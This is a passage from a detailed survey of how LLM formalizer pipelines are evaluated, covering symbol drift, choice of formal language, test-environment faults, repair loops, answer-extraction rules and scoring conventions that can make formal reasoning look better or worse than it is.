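| ProofWriter (Pyke) | 83.4% | 58.8% | 78.6% |

Averaged over the six rows, GPT-4 dropped from 88% to 57%. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 86% to 49%. (The text of the study gives an overall fall from 51% to 24%, which is hard to reconcile with its own detailed results. The size of the drop is similar either way.)

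The last column gives the results when the model kept a running table of which expressions refer to the same concept and gave each concept one symbol. GPT-4's average rose back to 81%. The running table added only about 3 points on the original questions, so most of the recovery probably comes from fixing symbol drift. The recovery is also good evidence that the reworded questions were still solvable. Telling the models to use consistent symbols and giving them examples made no significant difference.

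Most of the additional errors did not crash the program. The ordering puzzles were an exception, because their solver requires the program to define every variable before using it, so a second name for the same object caused a crash. The same symbol drift can therefore crash a program in one formal language and go undetected in another.

The newest model in this study is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and current models may well drift less. But real documents vary their wording much more than logic benchmarks do, so a high score on a repetitive benchmark is weak evidence that a formalizer would handle a contract or a news article well.

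A missing commonsense fact breaks the chain of inference in the same way. In the earlier example from Cheng and colleagues about Harry reading *Walden*, the general rule looks something like this:

```
all x all y (Person(x) & Book(y) & Reads(x,y) -> GainsKnowledge(x))
```

If the formulas leave out either "Harry is a person" or "*Walden* is a book", the rule doesn't apply and the answer becomes "uncertain". In a shorter example from Lam and colleagues, a reader can tell from "People like Mark love bbq" that Mark is human, but a solver can't infer this unless the formalizer adds it as a fact.

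These failures are easy to miss because "uncertain" is an allowed answer on many logic benchmarks and is sometimes correct. In the corrected version of FOLIO that Vaccarino and colleagues used, 75 of the 202 questions are labeled "uncertain". A formalizer that broke every chain of inference, and so always answered "uncertain", would still score 37%.

### The choice of formal language

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, separated loud losses, where a program fails to run, from silent losses, where it runs but gives the wrong answer. In their formula, overall accuracy is the share of programs that run multiplied by the share of those that give the right answer. If 80% of programs run and 90% of those are right, overall accuracy is 72%.

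One study tested seven models on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, two sets of synthetic deduction problems, using four formal languages. Programs that failed to run were not repaired and counted as wrong. On average, the models scored 46% with Pyke, a language of if-then rules; 54% with answer set programming, another rule-based language; 60% with the notation of NLTK, a Python toolkit; and 65% with standard first-order logic. The standard errors are close to 3 points, so neighboring scores are hard to distinguish.

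Comparing the last two languages isolates the effect of notation especially well, because they express the same logic and Prover9 solves both. A small 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 16% with NLTK's notation and 33% with standard logic. No language was best for every model, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with NLTK's notation (84%) than with standard logic (77%).

Each language also had its own typical errors. In answer set programming, models confused the two kinds of negation and wrote both at once. In Pyke, they left out line breaks. An earlier study, *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), found that overall accuracy differed by up to 53 percentage points depending on the formal language and the amount of context in the prompt.

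The choice of formal language still affects results with stronger models. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 70% of the problem versions when it called OR-Tools from Python and 52% when it used the same solver through MiniZinc, most likely because models have been trained on far more Python. A result for "formalizing" therefore applies only to the model and language tested, and a poor score doesn't show that the model misunderstood the questions.

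### Failures caused by the test environment

Sometimes the translation is fine and the test setup is at fault. Beiser and colleagues initially limited every model's output to 2,048 tokens, which was enough for ordinary chat models. DeepSeek-R1 needs more tokens because it writes a long reasoning trace first, and it averaged only 21% with first-order logic. When they raised the limit to 20,480 tokens, it averaged 85%.

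In *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) studied such failures in a neighboring field, translation between programming languages. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder translate programs between C, C++, Java, Python and Go, then inspected 150 of the roughly 600 GPT-4o translations that failed their tests. They attributed a failure to the environment only if the unchanged code passed after they corrected the settings.

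Many translations passed, but some C programs failed because the test script didn't link the standard mathematics library, which takes one extra flag in the compile command. Others needed libraries for cryptography or very large numbers. Some Python and Java translations ran the right algorithm but exceeded time limits meant for a faster language. On one benchmark, 5–10% of the cases had faulty tests because a language model made mistakes when converting the tests from Python to Java.

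Rabbi and colleagues don't report what share of the 150 failures came from the environment, so their study shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. Formalizers face similar risks, since their programs also depend on installed libraries, solver versions and time limits. A crash caused by a missing library looks like a fault in the program unless someone reads the log.

Models can also be marked wrong because the question contains errors. Vaccarino and colleagues noticed that both Claude models did unexpectedly badly on the floor-tile problems in Planetarium, a benchmark for writing planning files. In half of the 6,172 floor-tile problems, a template error had replaced each robot's position with the robot's own name, giving sentences such as "The robot is at tile robot1." The same questions also reversed which tile was above or to the right of another. The models had translated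 the faulty text faithfully, but the scorer marked them wrong because it compared their files with the original, correct layout. All four models in the study scored 0 out of 58 on a sample of these questions. With the text repaired, Haiku got 52 right and Sonnet 49.

### What repair can recover

When a program crashes, the usual remedy is to send it back to the model with the error message. Pan and colleagues' system also includes examples of common errors and their fixes in the prompt. The loop repeats until the program runs or the allowed attempts run out.

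Repair works well for visible failures, such as crashes, but does almost nothing for programs that run and return a wrong answer. When Vaccarino and colleagues limited repair to programs that had failed to run, accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points on constraint problems, where crashes were common. Accuracy didn't improve on logic and planning problems, where nearly every wrong program ran. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* allowed up to four rounds of repair and compared the first working version of each Python program with the final one. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points in three of four settings and fell slightly in the fourth. Almost all the gains came from cases where the earlier version had crashed or returned the wrong format.

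Repair can even turn a failure that produces an error message into one that doesn't. If the line `Bob != 2` in the seating program contained a typing error, deleting the line would remove the message. The program would then run with a clue missing, and the repair loop would stop.

Another option is to ask the model to review its program even when it runs. Vaccarino and colleagues tried this with one round of review and rewriting. It raised every model's average accuracy on the constraint problems, but across all the tests it broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct programs (11.8%), more than it fixed. The models found fault with far too many correct programs, including 91% of those the Claude models reviewed on logic problems. Sonnet's accuracy on planning files fell from 79.7% to 70.3%.

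The repair system DRAGO uses ordinary software to look for specific faults in a program, such as contradictory premises, an unreachable planning goal, or a different number of objects than in the question. A language model then rewrites the program, and DRAGO keeps the new version only if it has fewer faults and passes several other checks. These repairs broke 1.3% of the correct programs and raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 points over unrepaired programs.

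DRAGO still can't reliably detect a missing constraint. The seating program without Bob's clue is well formed, runs normally and has a solution, so it contains no obvious error for such checks to find. Vaccarino and colleagues call this the main blind spot of their method in all three formal languages.

Translating the question several times and comparing the results doesn't solve the problem either, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. On the hard questions in ProverQA, about 23% of Sonnet's first answers were wrong. When Sonnet translated each question three times, its answers disagreed on only 7 of the 500.

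## Answers lost between the solver and the score

Even if the formalizer translates the seating puzzle faithfully and Z3 finds the right seating, the answer can be lost before it is scored. If the question asks for the names from left to right, the report might give them in the order Z3 lists them, "Ann, Bob, Cy", instead of "Ann, Cy, Bob". A poorly written scorer might also miss a correct report.

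### Reporting the solver's result

In many systems, a language model words the result for the user. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, separate three conditions for a correct answer to a yes-or-no question:

1. The model's program has the same correct verdict as a program that states the question as the user meant it.
2. The solver's verdict is correct for the program it ran.
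3. The conclusion in the final report follows from that verdict.

If all three conditions hold, the user gets the right answer, but the user can also get it when they don't all hold. With only two possible answers, a mistranslation can turn a "yes" into a "no" and a faulty report can turn it back. The first condition also doesn't require a faithful translation, since a program that omits a clue still meets it if the verdict happens to be the same.

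To test the third condition, Huang and Deng gave five small open-weight models a logical formula and Z3's verdict, then asked for the conclusion. Four models always reported it correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text in the prompt can make a model's report contradict the solver, but errors were rare without it.

This was about the easiest report a model could be asked to write. An itinerary with eight meetings gives a model many more chances to drop or swap something, so the error rate could well be higher. The models could also see the verdict, whereas those in the contract study by Wang and colleagues had to predict it and were often wrong.

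A system can avoid the reporting step by computing the answer directly from the solver's output. For the seating puzzle, these lines at the end of the Z3 program are enough:

```
m = s.model()
seat = {m[Ann].as_long(): "Ann",
        m[Bob].as_long(): "Bob",
        m[Cy].as_long(): "Cy"}
print(", ".join(seat[chair] for chair in (1, 2, 3)))
```

Some systems print the solver's result, such as "Ann, Cy, Bob", directly to the user without passing it through a language model. Huang and Deng prove that a rule like this removes reporting errors whenever the solver's verdict determines the answer. If the user also wants an explanation, a model can write one, and the software can print the computed answer above it.

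The rule that converts the solver's output into an answer has to be right. A program usually checks that a statement always holds by having the solver search for a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means yes and "satisfiable" means no. But a solver can also stop without reaching a result and return "unknown". A rule that prints "no" for everything except "unsatisfiable" would report every "unknown" as a definite "no".

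### How scoring software finds the answer

Most research on answer extraction concerns direct answering, where the answer comes at the end of a long text. The same kinds of software score formalizers. Suppose the question is which chair Cy sits in. Each of the usual methods can miss a correct output:

| Method | How it works | A correct output it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Searches for a set phrase, such as "The answer is" | "So Cy must be in chair 2", which lacks the phrase |
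| Last number or last letter | Takes the final number, or the final capital letter standing alone | "Cy is in chair 2, next to Bob in chair 3", which it reads as 3 |
| Model-based extractor | A second language model reads the output and copies out the answer | "Cy is in chair 3. No, Bob is, so Cy is in chair 2", if the extractor copies the first statement |

Evaluators often chain several rules to extract an answer. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a typical chain for GSM8K. The software looks first for a number after four hash marks, then for one in a typeset box, then for one after "the answer is", and finally for the last number standing alone. Fewer than 0.1% of outputs were unreadable, but this is weak evidence that the software extracted the right numbers, because the final rule will nearly always find a number, whether or not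 it is the answer.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a clear case of lost answers on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages. A widely used script deletes commas, takes the last number after the word for "answer", and drops any zeros after a decimal point. This works in English, but French uses a point to separate thousands, so the script reads "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. French also uses a decimal comma, so the script would read a price of "18,00" as 1800.

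With this script, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Allowing for French number formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting badly translated questions added another 8.4. The remaining gap between the two languages was 1.2 points, or three questions. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B scored only 45.2%, mainly because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. After both kinds of correction, it scored 91.2%. The low initial scores in French and Bengali were therefore mostly due to number formatting and translation errors, not worse reasoning.

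Taking the first letter of an output as the answer causes a different problem. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) discusses base models, which have learned only to continue text. Such a model might write "C. The answer is incorrect because...", as in a textbook's explanation of a common mistake, and the software would record C as the model's choice.

### One set of models, five extraction rules

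*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores depend on the rule used to extract an answer from a model's output. It tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two 8-billion-parameter models derived from DeepSeek-R1, mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It applied five rules and counted an output as wrong if the rule found no answer.

In one example, Qwen3-32B ended with the text of its chosen option, wrapped in typesetting commands, instead of the option's letter. The strict rule found nothing, and a rule with a wider set of phrases picked up an answer from the reasoning trace. The rule for the requested format found the option's text but not its letter. The last-letter rule returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option. Only the fifth rule, a flexible search for an option letter near the end, identified the model's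 answer.

The differences were even larger on GSM8K, where the researchers left out the last-letter rule:

| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Flexible | 33.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| Wider set of phrases | 89.6% | 63.1% | 83.4% |
| Requested format | 93.5% | 54.8% | 85.8% |

The near-zero scores are harmless, since nobody would believe that Qwen3-32B gets 3% on grade-school arithmetic. The scores in the middle of the table are more worrying. R1-Qwen3-8B beats Qwen3-32B by 52 points under the flexible rule but loses by 8 under the requested format. The requested format also needed a different prompt, which may account for some of the difference in that row. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored between 15.3% and 72.1% depending on the rule.

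Rankings changed even within one model family. Of the three Qwen3 models, the smallest ranked first on MMLU under the strict rule and last under the wider set of phrases.

As a remedy, Jo and colleagues propose "Answer Regeneration", in which the model receives the original question and its own output, followed by "Answer:", and briefly restates its answer. On MMLU, this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. The new scores also ranked the Qwen3 models by size, which the researchers take as a sign of accuracy. That is weak evidence, because a larger model need not do better on every test. Their human check is more convincing, because regeneration matched the human labels far more often than the rules did on 300 outputs where the two methods disagreed.

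Regeneration gives the model another chance to answer, though. Between 3% and 7% of the outputs stopped before the reasoning had finished, and regeneration produces an answer for those too. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.1% when Qwen3-32B restated them, so the stronger model was probably correcting some answers as well as reading them. The effect was small, and models with about a billion parameters restated the answers nearly as well as R1-Llama-8B itself. But the same effect would be a serious flaw in a test of formalizers, because a model that sees the question next to the solver's output can answer the question directly, and the solver would get the credit.

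### Unreadable answers and unmatched answers

The largest set of failure rates comes from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, who ran 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer, and limited outputs to 2,048 tokens. These are the shares of outputs in which a pattern-matching rule found no answer:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
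|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 16.1% | 1.2% | 18.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.0% | 25.4% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.3% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.3% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 8.6% | 1.1% | 23.4% | 93.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 16.7% |

Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B followed it far less reliably than Llama-3 8B on mathematics. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Llama-3 70B's failure rate was about 65%, and Qwen-3 32B's was about 20%. The second average is misleading because it gives each of two 30-question AIME sets as much weight as all of GSM8K, where Qwen-3 32B almost never failed. Many of the AIME failures probably came from the token limit, since a model that hits the limit never reaches its final line.

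An unreadable output is a lost answer only if it contains a right answer. Unreadable outputs lowered Llama-3 70B's score on MATH by 71.5 points, so more than three-quarters of them contained right answers. Unreadable outputs lowered Qwen-3 32B's average mathematics score by only 2.6 points.

Scoring software can also find an answer but fail to match it with the reference. For example, an exact string comparison fails if the reference is "C" and the model writes "Final answer: C) Paris". Qwen-3 32B lost half a point to unreadable outputs on multiple-choice questions, but it lost 23.3 points to failed matches, which dropped it about 18 places among the 36 models. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points to failed matches on reading-comprehension questions, often because its answer was longer than the reference. An audit that counts only unreadable outputs would miss nearly all of these losses.

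Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether an answer matches the reference. On multiple-choice questions, it agreed with the reference judgments 97.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for pattern matching. Using it only on unreadable outputs raised agreement to just 90.5%, which again points to matching as the larger problem. (The reference judgments came from another language model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 samples.)

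Requiring a stricter answer format can lose more answers than it saves. In one study, telling models to reply with only the final answer lowered average accuracy on GSM8K from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could no longer write out their working first.

Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still produce unreadable outputs. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (September 2026), a study of multiple-choice debates, reports rates of 4.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, 4.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 6.0% for Gemma 4 31B. Small formatting quirks can also make answers much harder to extract from some models than from others. In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rule worked on more than 95% of outputs from most models but only 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mostly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces.

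### Extractors that passed an audit

Extraction can be more reliable than this. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) used GPT-4o to extract answers to logic problems and estimated that it was 98–99% accurate. They sampled 100 outputs and had GPT-4o judge whether each extraction was faithful. It flagged five, and a human reviewer found one clear error and one doubtful case among them. In the clear error, the model being tested had changed part of its answer midway through, and GPT-4o had extracted the old version.

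GPT-4o checked its own extractions in this audit, and the human reviewed only ten of the 95 that it had not flagged. The audit could therefore have missed some answers that GPT-4o misread both times, but it would have caught an extractor as bad as the strict rules above.

Careful pattern matching can apparently do as well. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built a chain of rules for extracting answers after examining more than 5,000 outputs, and checked it by hand on 500. They report that it succeeded on 98.7% and extracted a wrong answer from 0.9%. The rule for boxed answers succeeded 94.2% of the time. The last resort, which searched the final lines for a number, succeeded only 72.1% of the time and extracted a wrong answer 8.7% of the time. The rules' success rates, weighted by how often each was used, average about 92%, so the 98.7%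 presumably includes answers that a later rule extracted after an earlier one failed.

The arithmetic prompts all asked for a boxed answer, and the researchers had tuned the extraction rules to their own tasks, so these extractors may be less accurate on a new benchmark or a model that writes its answers differently. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) sensibly corrects its scores for extraction errors. Its model-based extractors were 95–99% accurate depending on the task, and the researchers estimated the remaining error from a sample of human labels.

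### Two ways to count unreadable outputs

Even the best extractor will fail to find an answer in some outputs, and evaluators can either count these as wrong or exclude them. Suppose a formalizer attempts 100 questions, the extractor finds an answer in 80 of the outputs, and 60 of those answers are right. Accuracy is 60% if the other 20 outputs count as wrong and 75% if they are excluded.

| Convention | Calculation | Score |
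|---|---|---|
| Count unreadable outputs as wrong | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Exclude unreadable outputs | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% |

The first convention treats all 20 unreadable outputs as failures. The second in effect assumes that they were right as often as the others, which is generous if models mostly produce unreadable outputs on hard questions. If the scorer read the other 80 correctly, the true share of right answers is between 60% and 80%. A direct-answering model that scores 70% with every output readable would beat the formalizer under the first convention and lose to it under the second. Evaluators face the same choice when programs crash, because the scorer then has no answer to read.

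Some evaluators use a third convention. When the software in *ABCD* finds no answer, it picks one at random. With four options per question, these guesses would add about five right answers in the example, none of them produced by the model or the solver, and give a score of 65%.

The two main conventions, counting unreadable outputs as wrong and excluding them, can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logic and to construct counterexamples, then tested whether this helped it judge arguments. After this training, its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3% when unreadable outputs were counted as wrong, but only from 37.7% to 35.0% when they were excluded. The share of readable outputs had fallen from 97.3% to 61.0%, because the trained model often repeated the options or wrote endless derivations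 without choosing an answer.

Both scores are useful because the lower one measures what a user would get, and the higher one suggests that the model's judgment had not become much worse. But a better extractor would have found no answers in the unreadable outputs, so they don't count as lost answers.

Excluding unreadable outputs can inflate accuracy when the extractor also checks whether an answer is plausible. Srivastava and colleagues report excluding unreadable outputs from their accuracy figures. They also describe a check that accepts a list as the answer to a sorting problem only if it contains the right numbers in the right order. Taken literally, this check would make every wrongly sorted list unreadable, so only correct answers would be scored.

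An evaluator can check whether the choice of convention matters by scoring the missing answers in the least favorable way. The September debate study, which measured how often a model changed its answer after seeing other answers, did this for its newly added models by recounting every missing answer as a change. The main correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, so the study's conclusion did not depend on how it counted the 4–6% of answers that the software could not read.

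## When an artefact looks like a gain in reasoning

A typical study of formalizers reports that the pipeline beat direct answering on a benchmark, and gives formal reasoning the credit. The inference runs like this:

1. The pipeline scores higher than direct answering.
2. The two conditions differ only in the formal step.
3. So formal reasoning caused the gain.

A higher score with a formalizer may not show that formal reasoning helped. The scoring software may only have been able to read more of the answers. The conditions with and without the formalizer also often differ in other ways, such as when only the formalizer gets a second try. The term "formal reasoning" is also vague, because the formal step includes writing a program, running it and any solving the model did in its trace.

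### How readable answers raise a score

A pipeline's score depends on its coverage (the share of questions for which the scorer can read an answer), its accuracy on those questions, and the accuracy of any fallback that supplies an answer for the rest:

```
score = coverage × accuracy when readable
        + (1 − coverage) × fallback accuracy
```

Without a fallback, the second term is zero. Suppose a model answers directly, the scorer can read 85% of its outputs, and 80% of those are right. Its score is 85% × 80% = 68%. When the same model is used as a formalizer, it writes programs that print answers in a tidy format, so the scorer can read 98% of them, and 80% of those are right. Its score is now 98% × 80% = 78.4%. The formalizer leads by 10.4 points, although the two methods were equally accurate on the answers the scorer could read.

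This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because the unread answers may be right or wrong. Direct answering was right on between 68% and 83% of the questions, and the formalizer on between 78.4% and 80.4%. The formalizer could therefore be anywhere from 4.6 points worse than direct answering (78.4 − 83) to 12.4 points better (80.4 − 68).

If the scorer judges readable answers correctly, a higher score guarantees more right answers only when the gain exceeds the share of the baseline's outputs that the scorer couldn't read. Here the gain is 10.4 points and the unread share is 15%, so more right answers aren't guaranteed. The range of possible true accuracies narrows if some unread outputs contain no answer. For instance, if the formalizer's missing 2% were all crashes, its true accuracy would be exactly 78.4%.

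### A gain that came mostly from readability

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) measured this effect in *CAVEWOMAN*, a study of compressed text. They did not test code, but the scoring arithmetic is the same. They ran eight models on five benchmarks. In one condition, they told the models to answer in a telegraphic style, without articles, prepositions or conjunctions. In the baseline, the models reasoned step by step in full sentences. Answers the scorer failed to read counted as wrong.

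On the science and math questions from MMLU, the telegraphic style raised the score of Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model, from 36.5% to 71.9%. It also raised the share of outputs that the scorer could read from 49% to 88%. Accuracy on the readable outputs works out to about 74% before and 82% after. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the score would still have reached about 65%, so readability accounts for roughly 29 of the 35 points gained.

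Even the other 6 or 7 points are uncertain, because the readable outputs came from different questions in the two conditions. By the same method as before, the true effect of the telegraphic style lies between −15.4 and +47.5 points. Many of the unread baseline outputs may have contained no answer, since the researchers capped them at 400 tokens and a model writing full sentences could easily reach that limit before answering. In that case the model did fail more often in the baseline, but because of the token limit rather than its grasp of science.

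Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, showed the same pattern. Its score on these questions rose from 80.4% to 92.7%, but about 94% of the outputs that the scorer could read had already been correct.

In the part of the study that compressed the questions instead of the answers, Sonnet scored 1.0% on the original questions of CommonsenseQA, a five-option test on which guessing would score 20%. Removing the small words from the questions appeared to raise its score to 6.0%, but the scorer had been able to read only 3.7% of the original outputs. A score as far below chance as 1.0% is a good sign that the evaluation is losing answers.

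Adeyemi and colleagues decided to report a gain from compression only where the scorer could read at least 95% of the baseline outputs. With that cutoff, unread baseline answers can explain at most 5 percentage points of any gain. Of their 80 combinations of model, benchmark and compression type, 45 did not meet the cutoff.

### Fallbacks

The second premise, that only the formal step differs, fails when the pipeline has a fallback. The 2023 system of Pan and colleagues used chain-of-thought to answer whenever a program would not run, so its score mixes the solver's answers with the model's own.

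Their results are detailed enough to separate the two. On AR-LSAT, a set of law school admission questions, 32.6% of GPT-4's programs ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The solver thus contributed 32.6% × 60.0% = 19.6 points of the system's 43.0%. The other 23.5 points came from the chain-of-thought fallback, so more than half of the system's right answers came from the method it was meant to improve on. The fallback's accuracy was about 35%, almost the same as chain-of-thought's accuracy on the whole test.

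Here is the same calculation for all five of their datasets, with GPT-4 and no retries:

| Dataset | Programs that ran | Solver alone | Solver with fallback | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 32.6% | 19.6% | 43.0% | 35.1% |
| FOLIO | 79.9% | 64.2% | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| ProofWriter | 99.0% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 68.1% |
| Ordering puzzles | 100% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 75.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 98.8% |

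With the fallback, the system beats chain-of-thought on four datasets. Without it, the solver would win on only two.

The gain on AR-LSAT may still be real. The fallback used the same method as the baseline, with the same examples and minimal randomness, so it probably gave the same answers to the same questions. If so, all of the system's 8-point lead came from the third of questions for which GPT-4 wrote a program that ran. Chain-of-thought would have got about 36% of those right, against the solver's 60%. This is good evidence that the solver helps when GPT-4 can write a working program, but it doesn't show that formalizing is a better way to answer law school questions in general, because GPT-4 usually couldn't write a program that ran.

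Beiser and colleagues left out any fallback to see the unfiltered effect of each formal language. They also wrote that the reasons for the reported success of Pan and colleagues' system and similar systems remain unclear, and listed retries after errors among the possible causes.

### Retries and calling conventions

Retries raise coverage, the share of questions with a program that runs, but a direct answer normally gets only one attempt. Suppose 60% of a model's first programs run, and each new attempt has the same chance of running. After up to five attempts, 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, of the questions have a program that runs. If 80% of the programs that run are right, the score rises from 48% to 79%, although the model has become no better at translating.

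Real retries are less effective than this, because a model tends to make the same mistake again. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o wrote programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, without seeing an example. After ten attempts, 80 of 1,319 problems still had no code that ran. Retries helped most with Prolog and with smaller models, so the number of retries can also change a comparison between languages or model sizes.

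Pan and colleagues reported results with retries separately from their main results. On AR-LSAT, retries raised the share of GPT-4's programs that ran from 32.6% to 39.8%, while accuracy on the programs that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%.

The way a model has to call a tool also matters, and can lower the pipeline's score. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models a calculator for grade-school word problems padded with irrelevant text. They also tested two conditions between ordinary reasoning and full tool use. In one, the model wrote in the tool-call format but had no tools. In the other, it called a dummy tool that did no calculation.

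| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-call format, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Dummy tool | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Models score 21 to 28 points higher with the calculator than with the dummy tool, but 14 to 33 points lower than with ordinary reasoning, so whether tools appear to help or hurt depends on the baseline. The dummy is a harsh baseline because a model that calls a tool and gets nothing useful back is worse off than one that never made the call. Comparisons with the dummy therefore probably overstate both the harm from the calling procedure and the benefit of the calculator, although the overall loss relative to ordinary reasoning is unaffected.

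Zhang and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got right with the working tool and wrong with the dummy. The model could answer many of them with no tool. Counting those as successes for the calculator would credit it with answers the model could produce by itself.

### Writing code and running it

Even when coverage is equal and neither side gets extra help, a comparison between direct answering and formalizing changes two things at once. The model writes code instead of words, and an interpreter carries out the steps instead of the model. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these changes by adding a condition in which the model writes a program and then works through it without an interpreter.

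| Route | What the model writes | What carries out the steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Reasoning in ordinary language, with code forbidden | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program | The model, tracing the program in words | 17.37% |
| Executed code | The same Python program | Python | 48.84% |

The words and simulated-code routes differ in whether the model writes its solution as code. The simulated-code and executed-code routes use the same program and differ only in what runs it.

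The test had 1,113 problems across 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including arithmetic, sorting, shortest paths and the traveling salesman problem. Six models attempted each problem three times by each route. The models were Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, Mistral's Codestral and Mixtral-8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Writing code made almost no difference (+0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.30 to +0.61), but running it added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71). The advantage held for every model and grew as the problems got harder. Tong and colleagues conclude that, on these tasks, code helps mainly because a reliable machine can execute it.

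The result for execution is convincing, but the one for writing code is weaker. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a model on the simulated-code route could have written a program, ignored it and answered the question directly. The words and simulated-code routes would then be nearly the same, and equal scores would be weak evidence about whether thinking in code helps.

Another of their experiments suggests that using code slightly lowers performance. They translated programs back into ordinary language, gave the result to a model as its reasoning, and found no significant difference from reasoning originally written in words. In a closer look at Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the translated reasoning did worse at every setting they tried, by 4.5 to 13.3 points. The translation may have lost something the program contained.

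Tong and colleagues did not grade their programs for leakage, but their design limits how much hardcoded answers could contribute to the gain. If a program only prints an answer, the model can simulate it just by reading it. The simulated-code and executed-code routes would give the same answer, right or wrong, and the program would add nothing to the gap between them.

Python got the right answer and the simulation didn't in 33.08% of attempts, and the reverse happened in 1.61%, which gives the 31.47-point gain. Hardcoded programs would mostly fall among the 15.76% of attempts in which both routes were right, so leakage could account for up to about a third of the executed-code route's score but very little of its advantage. Partly hardcoded programs are harder to rule out because they leave some calculation for Python.

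**Lost answers are a bigger concern.** On ten of the 40 tasks, every model scored zero by every route. These tasks were in groups that include sorting and scheduling. Claude Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to have failed every time to write a Python program that sorts a list, so the scorer may have rejected correct answers because of their format. If so, the measured benefit of execution is probably too low, because the models would have solved more of these problems by running Python than on their own.

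Unread answers cause more trouble in a follow-up test of two stronger models on 350 of the problems. Tong and colleagues divided the number of right answers by the number of readable ones, and the share of readable answers differed greatly between routes. Counting unread answers as wrong gives a different picture:

| Model | Unread answers | Words | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
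| GPT-5.4 | Excluded | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Counted as wrong | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Excluded | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Counted as wrong | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |

For GPT-5.4, executed code comes out ahead either way. For Claude Opus 4.6, executed code drops from first place to last. Only 138 of Opus's 350 attempts with executed code produced a readable answer, and 107 of those were right. Its true accuracy with executed code could be anywhere from 31% to 91%, so the test can't rank the routes for Opus. For the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, executed code goes from 8 points ahead of words to 2 points behind.

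### When formalizing scores lower

A loss for formalizing needs the same scrutiny as a gain. The most detailed comparison unfavourable to formalizers is *Reality Check*, first posted in May 2025. Amonkar and colleagues tested four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5) and two without long reasoning traces (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model attempted 100 problems from each of four datasets. Three were the calendar, meeting and logic-grid tasks also used in the 2026 study, and the fourth was Trip Planning, in which the model must find a route through several cities using only direct flights.

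Each model attempted every problem in three ways, by answering directly, by writing a plain Python program, and by writing a program for Z3. The researchers wrote out the constraints of each planning problem formally and accepted any answer that satisfied them all. For the logic grids, which have a single solution, they required an exact match.

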